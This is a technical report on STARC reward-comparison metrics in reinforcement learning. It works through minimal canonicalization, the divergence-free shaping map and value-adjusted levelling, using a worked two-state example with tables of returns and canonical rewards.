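# Minimal canonicalization and value-adjusted levelling in STARC reward metrics

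## When do two reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. For most real tasks, it is very hard to write a reward function by hand that never rewards the wrong thing. Researchers therefore often use reward learning, which fits a reward function to data such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours or an expert's demonstrations. They then need to know how far the learnt reward function is from the true one. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of distances designed to measure this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced them and proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function.

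The more obvious ways to check a learnt reward function each have a defect. Accuracy on a test set only covers data like that in the test set, and an agent that optimises the learnt reward function will soon reach situations unlike those. Training an agent on the learnt reward function and scoring it by the true one takes a lot of computation, and when the agent scores badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward function or the training was at fault. Comparing two reward functions number by number takes little computation but is a poor guide to behaviour, because many reward functions with very different values rank all possible behaviours in the same order. A STARC metric begins by replacing each reward function with one standard representative of its group, so it must be clear which reward functions belong in the same group.

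### The setting, and a two-state example

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ, a start distribution over states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. For each state s and action a, τ(s,a) gives the probabilities of the possible next states s′, and R assigns a real number R(s,a,s′) to each transition. The theory assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. Unreachable states can be deleted.

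A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows π produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ·R(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²·R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s, and J(π) is the average of V^π over the start-state distribution. The *policy ordering* under a reward function is the ranking of all policies by J. Two reward functions R1 and R2 have the same policy ordering when, for every pair of policies π and π′, J1(π) > J1(π′) exactly when J2(π) > J2(π′).

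One small example will run through the whole report. There are two states, x and y, and two actions, stay and move. Stay keeps the agent where it is and move takes it to the other state, in both cases with certainty. The discount rate is γ = 1/2, and the agent starts in x or y with equal probability. Only four kinds of step can ever happen, so four numbers describe the rewards an agent can actually collect. In the order (x,stay), (x,move), (y,stay), (y,move), the three reward functions of interest are:

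- R1 = (0, 0, 1, 0), which rewards staying in y
- R2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), which rewards moving out of x
- R3 = (−2, −4, 2, 2), which at first sight resembles neither

The four deterministic policies are SS, SM, MS and MM, where the first letter is the action in x and the second the action in y (S for stay, M for move). Under R1, an agent following MS earns 1 at every step once it is in y, so V(y) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. From x it earns nothing on its first step and moves to y, so V(x) = 0 + ½·2 = 1. Averaging over the two start states gives J = 1.5. Under R2, the policy MM satisfies V(x) = 1 + ½·V(y) and V(y) = ½·V(x), so V(x) = 4/3, V(y) = 2/3 and J = 1. The other entries are calculated the same way.

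| Policy | Action in x | Action in y | J under R1 | J under R2 | J under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | stay | stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SM | stay | move | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| MS | move | stay | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| MM | move | move | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Policies that randomise do no better than the best of these four and no worse than the worst.

Every entry in the table's R3 column is twice the R1 entry minus 2, so R1 and R3 rank the policies identically. The best policy under R2 is MM, and no policy does worse than MM under R1. Yet R2 is much closer to R1 than R3 is in ordinary Euclidean distance. The difference R1 − R2 is (0, −1, 1, 0), so R1 and R2 are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The difference R1 − R3 is (2, 4, −1, −2), whose squares add up to 25, so R1 and R3 are 5 apart.

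The problem is not limited to this example. Skalse and colleagues point out that R and c·R order policies the same way for any positive c, although a large enough c puts them arbitrarily far apart. For a tiny ε, ε·R and −ε·R are very close together but order policies in opposite ways, unless R gives all policies the same return.

### Regret and range

Suppose R1 is the true reward function, but an agent optimises R2 instead. It moves from a policy π1 to a policy π2 that is at least as good under R2, so J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). The *regret* is the return lost under R1, J1(π1) − J1(π2).

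A raw loss means little without a scale, since doubling every reward doubles it. The *range* of a reward function supplies the scale. It is the best expected return minus the worst, max J − min J, over all policies. From the table, the range of R1 is 1.5, that of R2 is 1 and that of R3 is 3. Regret usually appears as a fraction of the range of the true reward function. (If the range is zero there is nothing to lose and nothing to divide by, and for this reason the formal statements multiply by the range instead of dividing.)

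Let π1 be MS, the best policy under R1, and let π2 be MM, the best policy under R2. Switching from π1 to π2 loses 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 under R1. This is the entire range of R1, so the regret as a fraction of the range is 1, the maximum. If R3 replaces R2, the regret is never positive for any two policies, because a switch that is no worse under R3 is also no worse under R1.

The definition covers every pair of policies because comparing only the optimal ones can understate the worst-case regret. If the roles are reversed, so that R2 is the true reward function and the agent optimises R1, the loss between the two optimal policies is J2(MM) − J2(MS) = 0.5, half the range of R2. But an agent that starts at MM and stops at SS before reaching MS raises J1 from 0 to 1 and lowers J2 from 1 to 0. The worst-case regret is therefore 1 in this direction too.

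### Three changes that leave the ordering alone

R3 agrees with R1 because it is built from R1 by two operations that never change how policies are ordered. A third operation also preserves the ordering, but the four-number notation used so far does not show it.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. This multiplies every expected return by c, so the ranking of policies does not change.

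*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, takes any function Φ of the state (the potential) and changes the reward to

R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel. The first step contributes γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the next contributes γ·(γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), whose second term cancels γ·Φ(s₁). This continues at every step, and γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) tends to zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not influence the first state, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) also notes, so every policy's J falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over the start distribution.

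R3 is 2·R1 shaped with Φ(x) = 4 and Φ(y) = 0. Doubling R1 gives (0, 0, 2, 0). The shaping terms are ½·4 − 4 = −2 for staying in x, 0 − 4 = −4 for moving out of x, 0 for staying in y, and ½·4 − 0 = 2 for moving out of y. The sum is (−2, −4, 2, 2). The average of Φ over the two start states is 2, which explains the "twice the R1 entry minus 2" in the table. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. With γ = 1/2, adding 1 everywhere is the same as shaping with Φ = −2 in both states.

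*S′-redistribution* changes R(s,a,s′) without changing its average over next states drawn from τ(s,a), for any state s and action a. Expected return J depends on the reward only through these averages, so it stays the same. For example, if an action leads to two next states with probability one half each, rewards of 1 and 0 for the two outcomes give the same expected return as 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5.

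Shaping and S′-redistribution both add a term to the reward, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a test for such additions. An added reward F preserves the policy ordering of every reward function exactly when all policies are optimal under F alone, meaning they all have the same expected return. The shaping term in the example, (−2, −4, 0, 2), passes because each of the four policies has an expected return of −2 under it.

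### Why nothing else does

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if one can turn the first into the second by potential shaping (with the discount rate γ), S′-redistribution (with the transition function τ) and positive scaling, in any order. The arguments above prove the "if" half. The "only if" half takes more work, but its proof is worth following because its main tool is used again later in the theory.

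That tool is the *occupancy measure* of a policy, the vector of discounted expected visits the policy makes to each transition. The expected return is the dot product of this vector with the reward. In the example, MS has occupancy measure (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0). The agent starts in x half the time and then moves once, which gives the 0.5. Its discounted stays in y total 2 when it starts in y and 1 when it starts in x, which average to 1.5. The dot product with R1 is 1.5, the expected return of MS under R1. The vector is (1, 0, 1, 0) for SS, (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5) for SM, and (0, 1, 0, 1) for MM. For every policy, the entries add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 here.

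The return J is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so policies with the same return lie on a flat slice through the set of occupancy measures, and the slices for different returns are parallel. If two reward functions rank all policies alike, they must cut the set into the same slices in the same order, so J1 = a·J2 + b for some a > 0 and some constant b. Positive scaling accounts for a, and shaping with a constant potential accounts for b. The remaining step is to find all pairs of reward functions for which J1 = J2.

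The proof works by counting dimensions. In the example, averaging a reward function over next states gives a point in a four-dimensional space. The occupancy measures of SS, SM and MS are linearly independent, and that of MM equals 2·SM + 2·MS − 3·SS. A reward under which every policy has return zero must therefore be orthogonal to three independent vectors, which leaves only the multiples of (−1, −3, 1, 3). This vector is the shaping term for Φ(x) = 2 and Φ(y) = −2, a potential whose average over start states is zero. So if two reward functions give every policy the same return, their averaged versions can differ only by shaping.

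The general case works the same way. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| averaged rewards, and the occupancy measures span |S|(|A|−1)+1 dimensions. The rewards that give every policy zero return fill the remaining |S|−1 dimensions, exactly the number supplied by potentials with average zero over the start states. The difficult step is showing that the occupancy measures span all |S|(|A|−1)+1 dimensions. Skalse and Abate prove this using invariance of domain, a theorem in topology, and their proof needs every state to be reachable.

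The start distribution affects how a reward function ranks policies, but Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if two reward functions rank policies the same way for one start distribution, they do so for all of them.

A weaker condition than this is that two reward functions have the same optimal policies. For example, the reward function (0, 3, 2, 0) has the same optimal policy as R1, namely MS. But it gives MM a return of 3 and SS a return of 2, while R1 ranks SS above MM. Two agents trained on these reward functions might therefore behave differently if they stopped short of the optimum. Reinforcement learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find the best policy, so it is safer to preserve the full ordering of policies, as STARC metrics do.

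### Why the next state matters

Canonicalization is the first step of a STARC metric. The STARC paper defines it so that two reward functions have the same output exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The common shorthand that canonicalization removes potential shaping is therefore incomplete. The older EPIC and DARD distances remove only potential shaping.

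S′-redistribution is easy to overlook because it does nothing to many reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is no next-state argument to vary, so S′-redistribution becomes the identity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the paper that introduced S′-redistribution. It also has no effect on the four-number lists above, because they record one number for each state and action, and each number is already an average over next states.

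S′-redistribution still plays a role for reward functions that depend only on state and action. When transitions are random, shaping such a reward usually makes it depend on the next state as well, through the term γ·Φ(s′). Replacing that term with its average gives a function of state and action again, and this replacement is an S′-redistribution. In a deterministic environment like the example, the state and action already determine the next state, so R3 can be written as four numbers without this step.

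A reward function R(s,a,s′) for the example has eight entries. Four of them belong to *impossible transitions*, triples to which τ gives probability zero, such as staying in x and ending up in y. Let R1* equal R1 except that the triple (x, stay, y) has reward 1000. No policy ever collects the 1000, so R1* and R1 give every policy the same return, although they differ by 1000 in that entry. Potential shaping cannot turn one into the other. To leave the reward for staying in x unchanged, the potential must satisfy ½·Φ(x) − Φ(x) = 0, so Φ(x) = 0. The same goes for y, and a potential of zero changes nothing. Only S′-redistribution relates the two functions, so a distance that ignores it would be large between reward functions that give every policy the same return.

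In reward learning, a learnt model that takes s, a and s′ as inputs also outputs a number for impossible transitions, and the data may not constrain that number. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited noisy comparisons between possible stretches of behaviour leave the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. Demonstrations leave even more undetermined. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions with higher probability according to a fixed exponential formula, its behaviour determines the reward function only up to shaping and S′-redistribution.

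A transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another, so two reward functions that order policies the same way in the first may order them differently in the second. Suppose the stay action in x now slips to y one time in ten. Staying in x then has an average reward of 100 under R1* but still 0 under R1. The best policy under R1* is to stay in x and, after a slip, to move straight back from y. Under R1 that policy earns 0, the worst possible result, so its regret is the full range. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition function differs from the old one, an S′-redistribution under the old one can give the average reward under the new one any value. For the same reason, Skalse and Abate caution that R(s,a,s′) can be replaced by its average R(s,a) only relative to a single transition function.

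## What is a canonicalization function, and what makes one minimal?

The first step of a STARC metric replaces each reward function with the representative of its group. Skalse and colleagues require the map that does this, the canonicalization function c, to meet three conditions:

- *Linearity*: c(R + Q) = c(R) + c(Q), and c(k·R) = k·c(R) for every number k.
- *Same class*: c(R) differs from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
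- *One output per class*: c(R) = c(Q) exactly when R and Q differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

Below, two reward functions are *equivalent* if they differ only by these two operations, and the *class* of R is the set of all reward functions equivalent to it. Positive scaling is not one of these operations. A linear map c cannot remove it, because c(2R) must equal 2·c(R). A STARC metric therefore handles scale in a separate step.

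### Every canonicalization function is a projection

Consider the reward functions equivalent to the zero reward, which I will refer to as null rewards. Each of them has the form

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + Z(s,a,s′),

where Φ is any potential and Z is any function whose average over next states is zero for every state and action. Adding two null rewards gives a null reward, and so does multiplying one by a number. The null rewards therefore form a linear subspace, and R and Q are equivalent exactly when R − Q lies in it.

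Together, the three conditions make c a linear projection whose null space, the set of inputs it sends to zero, is the set of null rewards. R and c(R) are equivalent by the same-class condition, so c(c(R)) = c(R) by the one-output condition. A linear map that changes nothing when applied a second time is a projection. Its null space consists of the R with c(R) = c(0), and these are exactly the null rewards. Conversely, any linear projection with this null space meets all three conditions. The same-class condition already implies half of the one-output condition, because if c(R) = c(Q), then R and Q are both equivalent to the same output, and hence to each other.

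Counting dimensions shows how much a canonicalization function removes. A reward function has |S||A||S| entries. For each state and action, the function Z has |S| entries and one constraint (its average must be zero), so S′-redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S|−1) dimensions. Potentials add |S| more. None of these are lost or double-counted, because a non-zero potential always changes some average reward. To see this, take a state where Φ is largest in absolute value. The term γ·Φ(s′), averaged over next states, is at most γ times as large as Φ(s), so it cannot cancel it. Subtracting both contributions leaves

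|S||A||S| − |S||A|(|S|−1) − |S| = |S|(|A|−1).

In the two-state example, a reward function has 8 entries. S′-redistribution accounts for 4 dimensions (the rewards of the four impossible transitions) and shaping accounts for 2, which leaves 2.

The classes are parallel six-dimensional sheets that fill an eight-dimensional space. A canonicalization function corresponds to a two-dimensional plane through the origin that crosses each sheet exactly once, and c(R) is the point where the plane crosses the sheet containing R. The plane can tilt in infinitely many ways and still cross each sheet once, and each tilt gives a different canonicalization function.

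Skalse and colleagues draw an analogy with ordinary utility theory, in which an agent chooses once between lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Adding a constant to every utility changes no preference, so we can choose the constant that makes either the utility of a particular outcome or the average utility zero.

In the two-state example, the counterpart of the first convention is to shape each reward function until both moving actions have zero reward. Write p for Φ(x) and q for Φ(y). Shaping adds −p/2 to staying in x, q/2 − p to moving out of x, −q/2 to staying in y and p/2 − q to moving out of y. For R2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), the two moving rewards vanish when p = 4/3 and q = 2/3, which gives (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0). R1 already gives zero reward for moving, so it is unchanged, and R3 becomes (0, 0, 2, 0). With impossible transitions set to zero, this is a canonicalization function, which I will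 call the zero-move map.

### Choosing the smallest representative

A natural way to choose one plane is to take the smallest reward function in each class. A *norm* measures the size of a reward function as a single number. The Euclidean or L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A weighted L2 norm multiplies each square by a fixed positive weight before summing. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization function c *minimal* for a norm n if n(c(R)) ≤ n(R′) for every R and every R′ in the class of R. They introduce minimal canonicalizations because these lead to tighter regret bounds.

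Equivalently, c is minimal for n exactly when applying c never increases n, meaning that n(c(R′)) ≤ n(R′) for every reward function R′. This matches the definition because c gives the same output for every R′ in the class of R, and it is easier to check.

For any weighted L2 norm, a minimal canonicalization function exists and there is only one. The proof uses the inner product that goes with the norm,

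⟨R, Q⟩ = Σ w(s,a,s′)·R(s,a,s′)·Q(s,a,s′),

where the w are the positive weights and the sum runs over all transitions. Two reward functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Let X be the set of reward functions orthogonal to every null reward. In a finite-dimensional space, each R splits in exactly one way into a part in X and a null part, R = R_X + N. Define c(R) = R_X.

This map is linear, and R differs from R_X by a null reward. Adding another null reward to R changes N and leaves R_X alone, so equivalent reward functions have the same output. All three conditions therefore hold. For minimality, take any member of the class, R′ = R_X + N′. Since R_X and N′ are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives

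‖R′‖² = ‖R_X‖² + ‖N′‖².

This is at least ‖R_X‖², with equality only when N′ = 0. R_X therefore has a strictly smaller norm than every other member of its class, so a minimal canonicalization must map the whole class to R_X. For a weighted L2 norm, the minimal canonicalization is thus the orthogonal projection, while the zero-move map is an oblique projection.

### Computing it by least squares

Orthogonality also determines what the output looks like. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider the entries of c(R) for the different next states s′. With the unweighted norm, these entries must be orthogonal to every Z whose average under the transition probabilities is zero. Only multiples of the transition probabilities have this property, so

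c(R)(s,a,s′) = k·τ(s′ | s,a),

where τ(s′ | s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ and k is a number that depends on s and a. Impossible transitions have probability zero, so they always receive a reward of zero. R1*, which had a reward of 1000 on an impossible transition, has the same output as R1. With a weighted norm, the entries are proportional to τ divided by the weight, and the impossible transitions still get zero.

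If the average reward for (s,a) must be m, then k = m/C(s,a), where C(s,a) is the sum of the squared transition probabilities. The squared length of these entries is then m²/C(s,a). Suppose that staying in x slips to y one time in ten, as before, and that its average reward is 1. Then C = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the entries are about 1.098 for remaining in x and 0.122 for slipping to y. Their length is about 1.104, whereas a reward of 1 for both outcomes would have length 1.414. So in a random environment, the output for the unweighted norm usually depends on the next state, even if the original reward did not.

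S′-redistribution is now dealt with, and only the potential is left to find. We need the Φ that minimises

Σ [R(s,a) + γ·E Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]² / C(s,a),

where the sum runs over states and actions, R(s,a) is the average reward and E Φ(s′) is the average potential of the next state. This is a weighted least-squares problem with one unknown for each state.

In the two-state example every transition is certain, so C = 1 throughout. For R1 the sum of squares is

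(p/2)² + (q/2 − p)² + (1 − q/2)² + (p/2 − q)² = 1.5p² + 1.5q² − 2pq − q + 1.

Setting its derivatives with respect to p and q to zero gives 3p − 2q = 0 and 3q − 2p = 1, so p = 0.4 and q = 0.6. Substituting these into the shaped rewards gives (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), with squared length 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.70. For R2, the left-hand sides are the same and the right-hand sides become 2 and −1, so p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. R3 is equivalent to 2·R1, so its output must be twice that of R1.

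| Reward function | Minimal output (unweighted L2) | L2 norm | Zero-move output | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4) | 0.837 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| R2 = (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.548 | (−0.667, 0, −0.333, 0) | 0.745 |
| R3 = (−2, −4, 2, 2) | (−0.4, −0.2, 1.4, −0.8) | 1.673 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 |

As with any shaping, every policy's return falls by the average potential over the start states, which is 0.5 for R1. For example, the return of MS falls from 1.5 to 0.5·(−0.1) + 1.5·0.7 = 1.

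### Shaping as a gradient

*Calculus on MDPs* reaches almost the same construction through an analogy with physics. The work done by a conservative force, such as gravity, depends only on where a path starts and ends, and such a force is the gradient of a potential. The paper treats states as the nodes of a graph and allowed transitions as its edges. The gradient of a potential, written grad Φ, is then the shaping term, and the discounted return corresponds to the line integral. A bounded reward function gives the same return to every infinite trajectory from a given state exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

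Next comes a divergence operator, chosen so that ⟨R, grad Φ⟩ = −⟨div R, Φ⟩ for every R and Φ, as in ordinary vector calculus. Written out with all weights equal to one, the divergence at a state is

(div R)(s) = (sum of rewards on transitions out of s) − γ·(sum of rewards on transitions into s).

By the defining equation, a reward function is orthogonal to every shaping term exactly when its divergence is zero at every state. Each potential-shaping class therefore contains exactly one divergence-free reward function, which has the smallest L2 norm in the class. This follows from the same Pythagorean argument as before, applied to shaping alone.

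The minimal output for R1 passes this test. The rewards out of x are −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to −0.3. The rewards into x are −0.2 (from staying) and −0.4 (from moving out of y), which sum to −0.6. Half of −0.6 is −0.3, so the divergence at x is zero. At y, the outgoing rewards sum to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and the incoming ones to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the divergence is also zero.

The potential that gives the shaping part of R also has a direct formula, Δ⁻¹(div R). Here Δ is the Laplacian, the operator that takes the gradient and then the divergence. It has an inverse if γ < 1 and every state lies on some loop. For R1 the formula gives the potential (−0.4, −0.6). Subtracting its gradient is the same as shaping with (0.4, 0.6), the answer from least squares. The two equations for p and q are the Laplacian equations up to a constant factor.

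*Calculus on MDPs* also shows that this map never increases the L2 distance between two reward functions. The same holds for any orthogonal projection, including the minimal canonicalization. R1 and R2 are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and their minimal canonicalizations are about 1.10 apart. For R1 and R3, the distance falls from 5 to 0.84. The minimal canonicalizations of R1 and R3 differ only in scale, which the normalisation step removes.

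The divergence-free map is still not a canonicalization function in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because it leaves S′-redistribution in place. S′-redistribution depends on transition probabilities, and the graph records only which transitions are allowed. In the two-state example, if the graph contains only the four transitions, the two maps agree, because each action leads to a single next state and there is nothing to redistribute. If an attempt to stay in x can slip to y, the maps differ. There are then five possible transitions, so removing two dimensions of shaping leaves three, whereas a canonicalization function leaves only two. The extra dimension is an S′-redistribution that trades the reward for remaining in x against the reward for slipping to y.

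### Is the minimal map too expensive to use?

Skalse and colleagues left minimal canonicalizations out of their experiments because they considered them "prohibitively expensive" to compute, and recommended them for theoretical work instead. I think they are wrong about the computation for L2 norms in small environments. Their experiments used randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, so the least-squares problem has 32 unknowns and 128 squared terms. Solving it takes roughly a hundred thousand multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. The left-hand side of the equations depends only on the environment, so one matrix factorisation serves every reward function tested in it. The paper's appendix on large environments also notes that STARC metrics can be computed exactly in small environments, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

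The experiments included a stand-in called MinimalPotential, which finds the smallest reward function reachable by shaping alone. With the L2 norm, it is no easier to compute, although the paper describes it as easier. Without S′-redistribution, the number of squared terms rises from 128 to up to 4,096, one for every combination of state, action and next state, while the number of unknowns stays at 32.

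The remark is much more reasonable for large environments, where the potential is a function over a huge or continuous set of states and the agent usually has only samples of next states. Each squared term contains an average over next states inside the square. Replacing that average with a single sampled next state adds the variance of the sample to the expected value of the square, so minimising the result gives the wrong potential unless transitions are deterministic. The factor C(s,a), which is the probability that two independent draws of the next state coincide, is also hard to estimate when there are many possible next states, and it is zero when next states follow a continuous density. Value-adjusted levelling avoids both problems because it needs only an ordinary value function and samples of next states.

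### Minimal with respect to what?

"Minimal" means nothing until we have named a norm, and by itself the word does not favour one canonicalization function over another. In fact, every canonicalization function is minimal for some norm. Given any c, define

n(R) = ‖c(R)‖ + ‖R − c(R)‖,

where the bars denote the ordinary L2 norm. This is a norm, because c is linear and the two terms are both zero only if R is zero. If we replace R with c(R), the first term stays the same and the second vanishes, so c never increases n.

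More ordinary choices of norm also lead to different maps. If we keep the L2 norm in the two-state example but weight the two moving transitions more and more heavily, the minimal output for R2 shifts from (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) towards (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0), the output of the zero-move map. The unweighted norm is a choice too, since it counts a transition that policies almost never make as heavily as one they make constantly.

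Skalse and colleagues state that outside the L2 family, a minimal canonicalization function may not exist, and may not be unique if it does. An environment with one state and three actions shows how existence and uniqueness can each fail. Shaping there only adds the same constant to all three rewards, so canonicalizing means choosing a constant to subtract.

For the L2 norm, the best constant to subtract is the mean, which is a linear function of the rewards. For the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values, it is the median. Consider the reward functions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each has median 0, so each is already the smallest member of its class, and a minimal map must leave all three unchanged. If the map were linear, it would also leave their sum, (1, 1, 1), unchanged. But (1, 1, 1) is a constant, so it is equivalent to zero and the map must send it to zero. Therefore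 no linear map is minimal for the L1 norm.

The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, so the best constant to subtract is the midpoint between the largest and smallest reward. A minimal map would send (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and similarly for the other two. The three outputs add up to (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) when they should add up to zero. So there is no minimal canonicalization function here for L1 or for L∞. Each class has a smallest member in both cases, but the map to that member is not linear. Linearity matters because the later steps of a STARC metric put a norm on the set of outputs, which requires that sums of outputs are themselves outputs.

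With two actions instead of three, the L1 norm has the opposite problem, because infinitely many linear maps are minimal. Subtracting any number between a and b from the rewards (a, b) leaves a total absolute value of |a − b|, which is the smallest possible total. So for every t between 0 and 1, the map that sends (a, b) to ((1−t)(a−b), −t(a−b)) is linear and minimal.

In the two-state example, the member of R1's class with the smallest L∞ norm is (−1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2) on the possible transitions, and the smallest member of R2's class is (−1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). No other potential does as well for either reward, but the smallest members are not unique, because rewards on impossible transitions can take any value whose magnitude is within the norm. The two vectors above add up to (−5/6, −1/6, 1/2, −1/6), which has norm 5/6. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of R1 + R2 = (0, 1, 1, 0) gives a member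 of the same class with norm 1/2, so again no linear map is minimal.

For L1, the zero-move map is a minimal canonicalization function in this environment. It is enough to check reward functions that are 1 on a single transition and 0 elsewhere, because the L1 norm of any reward function is the sum of the contributions from its entries. The zero-move map leaves a reward for staying unchanged, with norm 1. It turns a reward for moving into two staying rewards of −2/3 and −1/3, whose absolute values also sum to 1, and it sends a reward on an impossible transition to zero. It therefore never increases the L1 norm. It is also the only minimal map. A reward for staying in one state has a strictly smaller L1 norm than any other member of its class, so every minimal map must leave the two staying rewards unchanged, and these span the two-dimensional output space.

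## How does value-adjusted levelling turn a value function into a canonical reward?

The minimal canonicalization searches for the potential that makes a reward function smallest. The other canonicalization function that Skalse and colleagues propose, value-adjusted levelling (VAL), involves no search. We choose a policy π in advance and use its value function as the potential. The formula is

c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[ R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γ·V^π(S′) ],

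where S′ is a next state drawn from τ(s,a) and V^π is the value function of π under the same reward function R that goes into c.

The first term is the reward for the step. The second subtracts the expected return of π from s, and the third adds its expected return from the next state, discounted because that state comes one step later. Together, the last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = V^π. The expectation then averages the result over next states, which is an S′-redistribution.

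The next state s′ appears only on the left-hand side, so the output is the same for every next state, including impossible ones. In the earlier variant of the example, where staying in x slips to y one time in ten, a reward of 10 for slipping and 0 for remaining in x has the same average as a reward of 1 for either outcome. VAL gives both reward functions the same output because V^π and the outer expectation depend on the reward only through its average over next states.

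To find V^π in a small environment, we solve a system of linear equations, one per state. Each equation sets the state's value equal to the expected value, under π, of the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This takes about as much computation as the least-squares problem for the minimal map, so VAL's advantage is in large environments.

### The output is an advantage function

Two of the three terms in the formula already have a name. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, so

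Q^π(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S′) + γ·V^π(S′) ].

VAL subtracts V^π(s) from Q^π(s,a). The result is the *advantage function* of π, which measures how much better or worse it is to take action a in state s and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

When π picks the action in s, the expected Q-value is V^π(s) by definition, so the advantages in each state average to zero under π. Conversely, if a function f of state and action averages to zero under π in every state, then the value function of π is zero when f is the reward, and VAL returns f unchanged. The outputs of VAL are therefore exactly the functions that average to zero under π in every state. A function of state and action has |S||A| entries, and the averages impose |S| constraints, which leaves the |S|(|A|−1) dimensions that the output space of every canonicalization function must have.

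Under the VAL reward, a policy π′ has expected return J(π′) − J(π), which is zero for π itself. This is because shaping with Φ lowers every policy's expected return by the average of Φ over the start states. Here Φ is V^π, and its average over the start states is J(π).

### Why VAL meets the three conditions

Value-adjusted levelling is linear in the reward function R. V^π(s) is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times that transition occurs when following π from s. These multipliers form a vector v_s, which depends on the policy, the transition function and the discount rate, but not on R. V^π(s) is the dot product of v_s and R, so it is linear in R, and the rest of the formula adds, subtracts and averages linear terms.

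In the two-state example, let π be the uniform policy, which stays or moves with probability ½ each. Starting from x, the first step puts weight ½ on each of (x,stay) and (x,move). After that, both states are equally likely, so the remaining discounted weight, ½ + ¼ + … = 1, is spread evenly over the four transitions, adding ¼ to each. In the usual order, this gives v_x = (¾, ¾, ¼, ¼). By symmetry, v_y = (¼, ¼, ¾, ¾).

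The output is in the same equivalence class as R because it differs from R only by potential shaping with V^π and then an average over next states, which is a form of S′-redistribution.

*One output per class.* Suppose first that R2 is R1 shaped with Φ. Along any trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ at the first state, so the value function of R2 is V1(s) − Φ(s). Putting this into the formula gives

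E[ R1(s,a,S′) + γ·Φ(S′) − Φ(s) − (V1(s) − Φ(s)) + γ·(V1(S′) − Φ(S′)) ].

The potential Φ enters once through the reward and once, with the opposite sign, through the value function, so every Φ term cancels, leaving the output for R1.

Suppose that R2 = R1 + Z, where Z averages to zero over next states for every state and action. The proof in the STARC paper does not work through this case. In the value function, v_s weights each transition by the discounted number of visits to its state and action, times the probability τ of its next state. In the dot product of v_s with Z, each state and action therefore contributes its discounted number of visits times the average of Z, which is zero, so R1 and R2 have the same value function. The outer expectation of Z is also zero, so they have the same canonical reward. This argument requires the value function and the outer expectation to use the same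 transition function.

The reverse direction follows from the same-class condition, as it does for any canonicalization function.

### The two-state example under the uniform policy

The vectors v_x and v_y give the values directly. For R1 = (0, 0, 1, 0), V(x) = ¼ and V(y) = ¾. The four outputs are

- staying in x: 0 − ¼ + ½·¼ = −⅛
- moving out of x: 0 − ¼ + ½·¾ = ⅛
- staying in y: 1 − ¾ + ½·¾ = ⅝
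- moving out of y: 0 − ¾ + ½·¼ = −⅝

The two outputs in each state add up to zero, as an advantage function of the uniform policy requires.

| Reward function | V(x) | V(y) | VAL output | L2 norm on the four possible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 3/4 | (−1/8, 1/8, 5/8, −5/8) | 0.901 |
| R2 = (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3/4 | 1/4 | (−3/8, 3/8, −1/8, 1/8) | 0.559 |
| R3 = (−2, −4, 2, 2) | −7/2 | 3/2 | (−1/4, 1/4, 5/4, −5/4) | 1.803 |

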